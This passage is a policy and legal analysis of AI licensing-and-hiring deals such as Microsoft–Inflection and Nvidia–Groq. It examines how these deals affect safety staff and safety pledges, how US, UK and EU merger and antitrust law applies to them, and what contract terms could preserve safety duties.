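The table's details on Adept, a developer of AI agents, come from Hutchinson and American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. Those on Character.AI come from Hutchinson and PYMNTS. Those on Windsurf, which makes a coding assistant, and Groq, which makes chips for running AI models, come mostly from a letter by three senators, published by the U.S. Senate (2026). The staff shares for the last three companies are press estimates.

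| Start-up and hirer | Price | Licence | Staff who moved | What the remaining company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adept, Amazon (June 2024) | Not announced; investors roughly recovered their $414 million | To its AI models, apparently non-exclusive | About 66%, including founders | Stayed independent under new managers |
| Character.AI, Google (August 2024) | $2.7 billion | Non-exclusive | About 30 of 130, including both founders | Kept running its chatbots |
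| Windsurf, Google (July 2025) | $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive | About 40 of 250, including the chief executive and a co-founder | Sold itself to Cognition, another coding company, within days |
| Groq, Nvidia (December 2025) | $20 billion | Non-exclusive | About 90%, including the founder and the president | Said it would stay independent and keep its cloud service running |

The price of a deal is a poor guide to how much of the start-up remains. Nvidia paid more than seven times as much in the Groq deal as Google paid in the Character.AI deal, but Groq apparently kept only a tenth of its staff, while Character.AI kept about three-quarters. Character.AI could still do a lot of safety work. In October 2024, when a family first sued it over the death of a child, it announced that it had hired a head of trust and safety. A year later, it barred under-18s from open-ended chats. The lawsuits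 may have done more than the terms of the deal to prompt these steps, but the steps would have been much harder for a company that had lost nine-tenths of its staff.

Public accounts of these deals, and of Inflection's, mention no duty on the remaining company to keep safety staff or maintain its deployed model. Character.AI told its users that most of the team would stay and keep building the product, and Groq made a similar announcement about its cloud service. Neither statement is known to reflect a contractual duty. The closest known term is Microsoft's promise to provide engineers to Inflection. It apparently obliged Microsoft to help keep something running, but the CMA redacted what that was and for how long. Inflection could presumably decline the help, and nothing in the unredacted passages required it to keep Pi online or safe.

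### Which obligations survive

When a company buys another by merger, it normally takes on the target's contracts. A licensing-and-hiring deal splits them up:

- **The old company** keeps its contracts with users and customers, because it is still the same legal entity. Inflection still had to protect what Pi's users had typed, and to report a data breach wherever a law or a contract required it. It also remained the author of its public pledges.
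- **The licensee** takes on the duties written into the licence, plus whatever the law requires of anyone who runs such a model. Inflection could have asked Microsoft to retest its model before using it. The published parts of the agreement mention no such condition, though the CMA redacted some of what the licence grants.
- **Nobody** is bound by arrangements that depended on particular people. If a safety team could delay a launch under an internal rule, that power disappears when the team leaves and nobody replaces it. The same is true of what its members knew about a model's weaknesses but never wrote down.

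Inflection's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) describes an independent in-house team that reviewed each model before launch and could delay the launch or scrap a feature. The team also monitored suspicious activity around the clock, with automatic alerts to experts on call. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes at least four full-time employees. Inflection published the policy in October 2023, less than five months before most of its 70 staff left.

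Inflection's policy was not a contract, so the company could abandon it. Any safety staff who moved to Microsoft may have continued similar work with more funding and colleagues. But they would have been protecting users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, leaving the remaining Inflection staff to protect users of Pi.

### What became of Inflection's pledges

In July 2023 Inflection was one of the first seven companies to make voluntary safety commitments to the White House. These commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights, and reporting on safety. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force, so Inflection's commitments did not end when staff left.

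Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions, based on what each had published by the end of 2024. Inflection scored 11 out of 30 (36.7%), the lowest of the first seven signatories, which averaged 69%. It got no points for protecting model weights or for testing models against attack.

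Even that score is probably too high for the company that remained after Microsoft's deal. Four of the eleven points were for labelling AI-generated audio and images, and Inflection received them automatically because its main models produced neither. Another four were based entirely on documents from 2023. One of these, which only Google also earned, was for giving its safety team real authority. The evidence was Inflection's October 2023 policy, but most of the company's staff had left by the time the scores were finalised. The remaining three points were for joining a government consortium, describing what its model could do, and working with a child-protection charity.

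Inflection had also promised to publish a technical paper on safety and, by the end of 2023, to open its bug bounty scheme to the public. Wang and colleagues credited it only with the earlier closed pilot and found no published safety evaluations. When MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress a year on, only Inflection did not reply.

The deal may not have caused all of this. Adobe and Stability AI got the same score without such a deal. Inflection was also much smaller than most of the other early signatories, and there is no score from before the deal to compare. The pledge Inflection signed covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model released at the time. Inflection described its last model before the deal as close to GPT-4, so on a strict reading much of the pledge may never have applied to the company. For the same reason, Microsoft's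 own White House pledge would not clearly have covered the model it licensed.

Inflection made its second pledge after most of its staff had left, which makes it stranger than the first. The company announced its new management team on 20 May 2024. A day later it was among sixteen companies listed in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to Freshfields, a law firm, signatories agreed that before a summit in France in early 2025 they would publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

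Inflection is not known to have published such a framework. Its 2023 policy sets no levels of intolerable risk, and METR, an AI evaluation organisation, did not include the company among the twelve it counted with published frameworks in March 2025. Staff losses again only partly explain this. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most signatories had not fully kept the promise, including Meta and Mistral AI, which had plenty of engineers. Inflection's new managers also knew how few people they had when they signed. They may have found the promise easy to make because the company was turning towards business software and might not build another leading model.

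Microsoft also signed both pledges, so the people it hired moved from one signatory to another. This was a coincidence rather than a term of the deal. If they had joined a company that had made no pledges, the White House and the two governments would have had no promise from the new employer to cite.

### The offer to OpenAI's staff

Even the possibility of such a deal can defeat a safety body. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, so it lacked only OpenAI's staff.

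Within three days of Altman's firing, Microsoft's Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Greg Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there, and his colleague Kevin Scott publicly promised jobs at matching pay to OpenAI's staff. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, so the board had to choose between bringing Altman back and keeping control of a company with almost no employees. It brought him back, and most of its members stepped down.

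The board's powers remained valid throughout. It could dismiss the chief executive and, in principle, stop a release, but it could not control where people worked. California law voids nearly all agreements not to join a competitor. OpenAI might have sued Microsoft over the hiring or the use of trade secrets, but it would have had few staff left and would have been suing the company that owned the servers it used. Four months later, Microsoft paid about 5% of the total price of the Inflection deal for a waiver of such claims, which gives a rough idea of their value.

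Microsoft had a reasonable motive for the offer, since it had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and stood to lose much of that investment's value if the staff scattered to other companies. Nadella also made clear he would be happy for Altman to return to OpenAI. The offer still let the employees leave with almost nothing to lose, which made their threat believable.

OpenAI's current safety committee could face the same threat if it halted an important model. Microsoft, whose licence lasts until 2032, could again offer jobs to the people who disagreed with the committee. Anthropic's trustees are somewhat better protected. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude, but they are not known to have a right to develop it further, so a team they hired might have to start again. The rule that takes voting shares from an Anthropic employee who joins a rival would barely discourage anyone from leaving,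 because they would keep their money.

A partner's licence could depend on how many of the developer's staff it hires after a safety body acts. For example, a partner that hired more than a fifth of the developer's technical staff within six months of a halted release would lose access to the halted model until the safety body approved it. This would stop the partner from getting both much of the team and the unapproved model, while leaving employees free to change jobs. It would be better than a promise not to hire the developer's staff for some months, which would be unfair to employees who had nothing to do with the dispute and can break US antitrust law.

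### The case for these deals

In 2013, the law professors John Coyle and Gregg Polsky studied ordinary acquihires and asked why a large company would buy a start-up when it could just hire the engineers. As Hutchinson summarises their answer, engineers gained more prestige by selling a company than by quitting it, and they wanted their investors to feel fairly treated. A sale let them leave a struggling project without ruining those investors. Tax was another reason, because money received for shares counts as a capital gain rather than pay.

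Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues (2025), in *Acquihires in the Technology Sector*, defend licensing-and-hiring deals. All four work at Analysis Group, an economics consultancy. They argue that people invest in start-ups, and work for them, partly because a large company may one day pay them to leave, and that fewer people would found or fund new companies if regulators prevented such payouts. They cite research that investors did well from the Inflection, Character.AI and Scale AI deals, although investors in Prompt AI, whose staff went to Apple, reportedly did not get all their money back. They also argue that a team hired together works better than the same people hired one at a time.

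This is a good argument for allowing the deals, and it extends to safety, though the paper does not make that point. The CMA found that Inflection had failed to grow its chatbot's user base and would have struggled to raise the capital it needed. If the company had run out of money instead, its safety staff would have left anyway and Pi might have closed suddenly. The Microsoft deal was probably better for Pi's users than a bankruptcy would have been.

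The defence is weaker on know-how. Caminade and colleagues cite studies finding that people who join a company through an acquihire leave at much higher rates than other staff, and that the most senior and best educated are especially likely to go. They find this reassuring because one company cannot keep all the talent for long. For safety it is worrying, because the few people who understand a model's weaknesses may scatter again within a year or two. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary acquisitions, but there is no obvious reason why people hired alongside a licence would stay longer.

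The custom that Coyle and Polsky described also protects only some people. Founders treat investors well partly because they may need their money again. They will probably never need anything from Pi's users or from the officials who collected the pledges, so nobody negotiating the deal has a personal reason to protect either group. The speed of these deals makes this worse. American Action Forum, a think tank that favors regulatory restraint, counts it as a benefit that staff can move within weeks instead of months or years, but that leaves very little time to hand over safety work.

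### Terms that would close the gap

None of these benefits depends on abandoning the start-up's promises. The parties could add the following section to the licence:

1. From the closing date, the Licensee shall perform each duty in Schedule A for every Licensed Model that it runs, and for any model it develops from one.
2. At closing, the Licensee shall pay $30 million into an account held by an independent agent. The Company may spend it only on running, monitoring and repairing the Deployed Model, or on closing it safely.
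3. The Company shall employ at least eight qualified safety staff for two years, or until it withdraws the Deployed Model if that is sooner. It shall give users 60 days' notice before withdrawing it.
4. Before any member of the safety team moves to the Licensee, the Company shall make a complete copy of its test results, incident logs and list of known weaknesses. Both parties shall keep a copy for five years, and each shall tell the other within 72 hours if it finds a new serious weakness.
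5. No waiver in this or any related agreement releases a claim under this section.
6. A Listed Evaluator may enforce this section by court order, and no one may amend it without the Listed Evaluator's consent.

Schedule A should not copy the start-up's public pledges word for word, but turn each one into something an outsider could check, such as a test by a named evaluator before release. The White House text, for example, asks companies to work on "protecting children", and Wang and colleagues had to invent their own test for whether a company had done so. The lawyers should also expect arguments about which models the Licensee has developed from a licensed one, because engineers can rebuild much of a system from memory. Applying the schedule to every model whose development the hired team leads would avoid that argument, but a large company would resist doing so.

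The $30 million matches what Microsoft paid for its waiver. Eight safety staff at $400,000 a year would cost $6.4 million over two years, leaving $23.6 million for computing. A popular free chatbot could use that up quickly. The company could then limit use of the chatbot, as Inflection did, or close it with proper notice. Any money left should go back to the licensee rather than to the start-up's shareholders, who would otherwise gain from cutting the safety team early.

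Written records also create security and privacy risks. A list of a model's known weaknesses would be very useful to an attacker, and some logs would contain users' private conversations. The licensee should receive the records through the same secure system as the model weights, with users' names removed.

The best time to ask for these terms is before anyone has made an offer. Hutchinson suggests that start-up investors protect their returns with contracts that define such a deal as a sale of the company, which could give them a right to be paid first, to demand an auction or to block the deal. A safety-minded investor could use the same definition and make its consent depend on the six clauses. After an offer arrives, the founders are negotiating their own future pay, and the other investors want their money quickly. The start-up's directors still have some power then, because the larger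 company needs their signatures on the licence and the waiver.

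## When merger law reaches these deals, and whether safety rights make it more likely

Merger law lets a government review, and sometimes block, a deal that might weaken competition. In the United States, a company that licenses a start-up's technology and hires its staff can usually avoid this review. In Britain, an investor might trigger a review by asking for a veto over a developer's releases. A deal that breaks up a safety team may therefore go unreviewed, while the prospect of review may discourage investors from asking for safety rights.

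### What companies must report in the United States

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 makes companies report large purchases to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. The reporting threshold rose from $126.4 million to $133.9 million in February 2026, according to Bracewell's *FTC announces HSR notification threshold and filing fee increases for 2026*. Companies must report a deal between $133.9 million and $535.5 million only if they are also above a certain size, according to DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds*.

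The buyer must also be acquiring voting shares, assets or an interest in an unincorporated business. Most of Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so buying them probably required no filing, even though they cost billions. Notes that convert into voting shares generally need no filing until the holder converts them.

An exclusive licence stops even the technology's owner from using it in the licensed field. It normally counts as a purchase of assets, because the licensee gets what an owner would have. A non-exclusive licence normally doesn't count, because the owner can keep using the technology and license it to others. Hiring staff normally doesn't count either, because they are free to resign. The deals involving Inflection, Character.AI, Windsurf and Groq all used non-exclusive licences. A start-up that has lost nine-tenths of its staff may be unable to do much with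 the technology it still owns, but that doesn't affect whether the deal must be filed under the ordinary rules.

Under the FTC's anti-avoidance rule, if companies choose a deal structure to escape the filing duty, the agencies can ignore the structure and apply the law to the substance of the deal. The maximum fine is $53,088 a day, according to a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, carried by Mondaq. Over a year that comes to about $19.4 million, or roughly 0.1% of the $20 billion that Nvidia paid in the Groq deal, so the fine might not deter a company in a hurry.

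A company that doesn't have to report a deal can still face a lawsuit over it. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids purchases of shares or assets, whatever their size, that may substantially reduce competition. WilmerHale cites the FTC's case against St. Luke's, an Idaho hospital group that had bought a large doctors' practice without having to report the deal. The FTC won, and the court ordered St. Luke's to give up the practice. A court could similarly cancel a technology licence, but it could not order engineers to return to their old employer.

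### What the American agencies have done so far

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in January 2026 that his agency was looking at whether AI companies should have reported their licensing-and-hiring deals. He thought a "one-size-fits-all rule" was impossible but said guidance might follow in the coming months. According to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire*, he also stressed that a deal must be reported only if someone acquires "assets or stock". The argument over these deals is largely about whether a team and a non-exclusive licence can together count as assets.

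Mark Meador, another commissioner, warned companies against "creative deal structures" and said that the FTC could examine a talent deal that nobody had filed, as Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) reported. He also worried that some companies hire experts mainly to keep them from rivals. That would be the worst case for safety as well, because the start-up would lose the people who understood its model and the new employer would have little use for what they knew.

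By March the FTC's top antitrust official was blunter, saying that reverse acquihires appeared designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). If the FTC could prove that about a particular deal, the anti-avoidance rule would apply. But companies can usually offer another reason. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark, so it didn't want to buy Inflection outright.

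The Justice Department has gone furthest. It opened an inquiry into Nvidia and Groq soon after they announced their deal in December 2025 and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to a New York Times report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. The department could seek fines but probably would not try to unwind the deal. Nvidia's spokesperson called the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Stanciuc pointed out that this defends the outcome but doesn't explain why Nvidia structured the deal as it did.

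Neither agency is known to have sued over a licensing-and-hiring deal. Three Democratic senators have asked both agencies to "block or reverse" any that work as "de facto mergers". Even a successful case might do little for safety, since the agencies would have to show harm to competition or a missed filing. They would have no grounds to sue if a start-up lost its whole safety team but remained a strong competitor.

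### The FTC's study of three partnerships

The FTC has also studied investment and cloud deals. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships, including decisions on new product releases and rights of governance or oversight. FTC staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they blacked out many details or left the companies unnamed.

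Several terms in partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers resemble what a safety-minded investor would want. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions, and at least one let the partners place engineers in each other's teams. One company called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. If a developer can give its investor advance notice of business decisions, it could presumably also give notice of a risky release.

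One partnership barred the developer from launching a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. A cautious developer might want to launch on its own service first, because it can watch its own users more closely and withdraw the model quickly. The term is commercial, but it affects safety because the developer would need its partner's permission for a slower release.

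The FTC's staff, who were concerned about competition rather than safety, warned that cloud companies could use what they learned about a partner's models, methods and revenue to build competing products. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. An investor's access to safety data raises the same concern, because a good safety report describes in detail what a new model can do.

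### Four British decisions

British merger law depends more on influence than American filing rules do. The CMA can review a deal that gives one company material influence over another, meaning the ability to affect the other's policy without controlling it. The next level is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy, and the highest is full legal control. Moving up a level can count as a new merger.

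The deal must also pass a size test. For the first three deals below, the usual tests were whether the target had UK turnover above £70 million or the companies had a combined share of at least 25% of some product or service. The turnover threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025, before the CMA decided the fourth deal.

| Deal and date of decision | Main question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, September 2024 | Did the staff and the licence amount to a business? | Yes. The CMA reviewed the deal and cleared it |
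| Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024 | Was the deal large enough to review? | No. The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence |
| Google and Anthropic, November 2024 | Did Google have material influence? | No |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 | Had Microsoft moved from material influence to de facto control? | No, though its influence was strong |

In the Inflection case, Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", as if it had hired engineers and bought a licence on the open market. The CMA decided that the team and the licence were worth more together than separately, and that part of Inflection's old business continued inside Microsoft. It thought the team's know-how would have been enough even without the licence, because AI technology soon becomes obsolete without the people who develop it. An American agency would find this reasoning useful, but would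 be interpreting a different statute.

The CMA counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business because Microsoft already had material influence over OpenAI. Microsoft and Inflection therefore met the size test, with a combined share of more than 25% of UK visits to chatbots, although Inflection's Pi contributed at most five percentage points. The CMA then cleared the deal because Pi was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter.

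Anthropic was too small in Britain for the CMA to review Amazon's investment. But the CMA accepted that rights to consult and advise could in principle contribute to material influence (*Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, 2024, as excerpted by Competition Intelligence, 2024).

The CMA learned of Google's similar rights by chance in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon. Google and Anthropic had put them in a side letter in October 2022. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) reports that Google could consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues but had no votes and no board seat. After reading many internal documents, the CMA found no material influence. The CMA has legal powers and still did not know of the side letter for 18 months, so a member of the public has little chance of finding a safety term in one.

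The CMA's inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI began after Microsoft helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023. *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of those events. The CMA thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's staff and executives had also put pressure on the board. By 2025 OpenAI had also found other investors and suppliers of computing power, so the CMA decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's policy.

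Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but by 2025 it was too late for the CMA to review that, because it normally has only four months from when a deal is completed or becomes public. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, warned that the decision to drop the probe was not "a clean bill of health", as the BBC reported in *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*.

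The same facts might produce a different result today. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than the turnover threshold. If only 1% of its roughly $33 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from Britain, its British turnover for that period would be about £250 million. A further test now covers buyers with large British businesses even if the target is small. If Amazon or Google gained important new rights over Anthropic, the CMA could review those rights much more easily.

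### Germany and the European Union

In November 2024, Germany's Federal Cartel Office concluded that hiring almost all of Inflection's team and taking a licence was a merger under German law, as it was under British law. The deal was also worth more than the €400 million that German law requires for companies with low sales. But the office could not review it because Inflection had no substantial business in Germany.

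The European Commission also considered the Inflection deal a merger. It was too small for the EU's own thresholds, so seven member states asked the Commission to take the case. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024 that a member state cannot refer a merger it has no power to review itself.

The Commission has since relied on states whose own laws let them call in small deals. In August 2025 the outgoing head of its competition department reportedly said it was encouraging member states to refer acquihires that fall below the EU's thresholds. Whether the Commission reviews such a deal therefore depends partly on where the start-up has users and which governments choose to act.

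Safety rights are less likely to bring a deal under EU merger law than under British or German law. The EU test is "decisive influence", which usually requires the power to determine or block major strategic decisions, such as the budget or the choice of senior managers. German law can cover a minority investor with "competitively significant influence", a lower standard that is closer to the British one.

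### Would a safety right count as influence?

The CMA's published decisions do not analyse a contractual right to delay a model, inspect safety tests or learn of incidents. Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board doesn't appear in the published text on their partnership, though the CMA removed many passages at the companies' request. But the decisions touch on safety in three places:

- OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. It offered this as evidence of its independence. If Microsoft had held a contractual right to set the safety budget, OpenAI could not have made that argument.
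- The CMA recorded that Microsoft's licence excluded technology related to artificial general intelligence. That clause kept something away from the investor, so it limited Microsoft's influence rather than adding to it.
- The CMA noted that, as far as Anthropic knew, no trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust worked or had worked for Google. A seat for Google on a developer's safety body would therefore probably have counted as a possible source of influence.

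The CMA's definition of policy covers how a company behaves in the market, including its strategy and its ability to achieve its commercial aims, so it includes decisions about when to release a model. An investor with an unrestricted veto over releases could block its partner's most important product, and the CMA gives contractual vetoes as an example of how one company can influence another. The investor's good intentions wouldn't change this, because the test is whether it could influence its partner.

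Ordinary investor protections are less likely to bring a deal under merger law. For example, an investor can usually veto new shares that would dilute its stake without acquiring material influence. The CMA treats a lender differently if its rights go beyond what it needs to protect its money. A safety covenant could exceed that limit because its main purpose is to protect the public. Drafters could reduce this risk by recording how a theft of model weights or a disastrous release would damage the investment.

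An investor with less existing influence faces more legal risk from asking for a safety right. Microsoft already had strong material influence over OpenAI, so a narrow safety right would be unlikely to give it de facto control. Google did not have material influence, the lowest threshold, over Anthropic in 2024, so a release veto could take it over that threshold and create a merger for the CMA to review.

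A narrow safety right probably wouldn't bring a deal under merger law on its own. Google had a large stake in Anthropic, supplied it with computing power, sold its models and could advise its managers, and the CMA still found no material influence. The CMA also found none in the case of Microsoft and Mistral AI, a French developer. Microsoft had a stake of less than 1%, no veto and no board seat, as Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* explains. Requiring a developer to tell such an investor about a serious incident would give the investor hardly any more say over business policy.

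Safety rights may also affect whether an investor has to file under American merger rules. An investor that buys no more than 10% of a company's voting shares can skip the filing if it invests "solely for the purpose of investment", which means it doesn't intend to take part in basic business decisions. The investor in the earlier example, which paid $200 million for 2% of a developer, would probably rely on this exemption. It could hardly do so if it held a veto over releases. The drafted covenant only requires an outsider's report, so the exemption might still apply, but a careful lawyer might file anyway because the fee and the wait of about a month are small relative to a $200 million stake.

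Board seats have stricter limits. Section 8 of the Clayton Act generally bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies above certain sizes. The FTC revises these size thresholds each year (Cleary Gottlieb, *2026 HSR Thresholds Announced*, 2026). The US agencies believe a company can also break the rule by placing different representatives on the two boards. Google, whose Gemini models compete with Anthropic's, would therefore risk breaking this rule if it put one of its executives on Anthropic's board to oversee safety.

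Microsoft's experience suggests that antitrust pressure can cause an investor to lose access to information. Microsoft obtained the right to a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's non-profit in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. The CMA later cited the loss of that seat as a sign that Microsoft's influence had limits. A spokesperson said at the time that regular stakeholder meetings would continue and would help "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security". Such meetings may be useful, but the company hosting them decides what information to share.

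### When a safety report is also a trade secret

Competition law also limits what rivals can tell each other. Under the drafted covenant, the investor gets 15 business days' notice of a release and a copy of the evaluator's report. That would be harmless if the investor were a pension fund, but if it were Google, a competitor would get three weeks' warning of the next Claude model and a detailed account of its abilities. Google could then bring forward its own launch or change its prices before customers had seen the new model.

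A right to delay the release would be more serious, because an agreement between competitors to hold back a product can break section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion. Courts are more tolerant when such a restriction is reasonably necessary to a legitimate project, such as an investment. A narrow safety condition in a $10 billion financing would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a stand-alone promise between two laboratories not to release models. The companies would still have to explain why the condition needed to give the rival any say over the release.

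Several features would reduce the covenant's risks while keeping most of its value:

1. The evaluator receives the full report, and a competing investor receives only a dated certificate that the evaluator has delivered it. The investor can still enforce the duty because it knows whether a report exists. It loses the chance to read an alarming report and object.
2. The evaluator's report, not the investor's consent, remains the condition for release. It is the investor's discretion that makes a veto look like influence.
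3. The investor's strongest rights begin only after a specified event, such as a theft of weights that the developer has reported to a regulator. For most of the contract's life the investor then has no say over business decisions. But the protection comes late, and would do nothing to stop a first disaster.
4. All large investors receive the same right. The CMA noted, though it didn't treat this as decisive, that other investors in Anthropic had consultation rights similar to Google's. A covenant in the standard venture capital forms would therefore look less like special influence for one company.
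5. Separate staff handle any technical details that a strategic investor must see. They should not work on its competing models, and a log should show who read what.

The best starting point is to limit what a rival can read and exclude the rival from the release decision. This gives up little safety and removes most of the rival's opportunity to interfere. A pension fund or lender that builds no models could still receive the full report.

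Similar care would help with the licensing terms drafted earlier. Giving the licensee a copy of the list of a model's weaknesses passes on useful know-how, which might slightly strengthen the argument that a business has been transferred. But the CMA already thought the team's know-how was enough to decide that question. Paying the start-up to keep eight safety staff and run its model properly could also help it remain a competitor, so fear of merger law is a poor reason to leave those terms out.

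### The lawsuit over slowing down

Some AI executives want their companies to be able to slow down together. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

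The subscribers' Sherman Act claim is difficult because it requires an agreement, and several executives can say similar things in public without having agreed to anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint describing similar conduct by competitors must also allege facts that suggest an agreement. Private messages about how long to delay particular models would be much stronger evidence than speeches.

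But if the companies had agreed on a slowdown, good motives might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already chosen competition, and an industry could not set that choice aside on the ground that competition was dangerous. An AI company would be making much the same argument if it said that competition was making everyone release models too soon.

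Supporters of a waiver have a good argument about incentives. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause partly because less careful rivals would carry on. A joint promise would solve that problem, but it is also the kind most likely to break antitrust law. Plaintiffs who prove an antitrust violation can collect three times their losses, so even a small legal risk may lead company lawyers to avoid useful conversations.

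Opponents fear that a waiver would protect the largest companies. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning it would help established companies keep out challengers. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering talks, whereas Law360 describes a broad exemption that would let companies coordinate a slowdown.

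The opponents have some historical support. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. Safety agreements between competing AI companies likewise need outside supervision, because the companies may benefit from making them weak.

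There are also options between a full exemption and no cooperation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. US law offers several routes:

- The Justice Department can review a plan in advance and state whether it intends to sue.
- Companies that register a joint research project can limit damages to actual losses rather than three times as much.
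- Under the Defense Production Act, companies can get an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises.

The first two routes suit shared test methods and incident reports, which help safety without limiting what anyone sells. A joint pause would need something closer to the third route, or a new law. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance, according to the business group's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Guidance would probably be enough for most safety terms in investment contracts. An independent investor can require an outside evaluation without a new law, because it isn't agreeing with a competitor to slow the industry down.

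### Could a merger authority impose safety duties?

An authority that objects to a merger can often accept promises from the companies instead of blocking it, but those promises must address the harm that gave the authority its power to intervene. The CMA must be dealing with a loss of competition, and an American agency must persuade a court that the deal threatens competition. Neither can demand safer models, an evaluator or a safety fund simply because the companies badly want approval. The CMA's inquiries into Microsoft, Amazon and Google never reached remedies, since it cleared the Inflection deal and found that it could not review the partnerships with OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic.

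A remedy meant to protect competition can sometimes protect the public in other ways. When Google bought Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, the European Commission approved the purchase in December 2020 on condition that Google would not use European users' health data for its advertising for ten years, and that an independent trustee would monitor compliance. DeepMind had made a similar promise about hospital records, but Google could not withdraw this one by reorganising a subsidiary. The Commission imposed the condition to protect competition in online advertising, not privacy. A similar remedy in an AI merger would also need a competition reason, for example that two developers had competed to offer business customers the safer model and would stop doing so after merging.

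National security reviews are a more promising place for safety duties. Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act, ministers can block a deal or set conditions on it, and the Act covers some licences as well as purchases of companies. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company. A condition on protecting model weights would fit much better under that law than in a competition remedy.

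The American equivalent, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, reviews foreign investors. It can require agreements that include security plans, approved directors and outside auditors, and it can fine a company that breaks one up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Such an agreement is close to a safety covenant enforced by a government. The committee cannot review a purely American deal, such as Amazon's investment in Anthropic. It can review a foreign investor's small stake in a sensitive technology company if the investor gets a board observer, a say in important technical decisions or access to confidential technical information. A foreign fund that wants to avoid review therefore has a reason not to ask for those rights, even if it wants them only for safety.

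## Suing an investor, host or licensee after harm

People hurt by an AI product normally sue the company that made it. If that company can't pay, perhaps because its engineers have left and its investors have taken the cash, the victims' lawyers will consider suing richer companies connected to it, such as an investor, the cloud provider that hosted the model, or a licensee that hired the staff. American law seldom holds any of these companies liable for the developer's wrongs, so a claimant usually has to show that the company being sued did something wrong itself. Safety rights can make that easier to show, which gives investors another reason not to ask for them.

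### Owners and buyers normally owe nothing

A shareholder can lose what it paid for its shares, but normally no more. If the developer in the earlier example went bankrupt after the attack on the hospitals, the investor would lose its 2% stake. The hospitals could not make the investor pay any of their $500 million loss.

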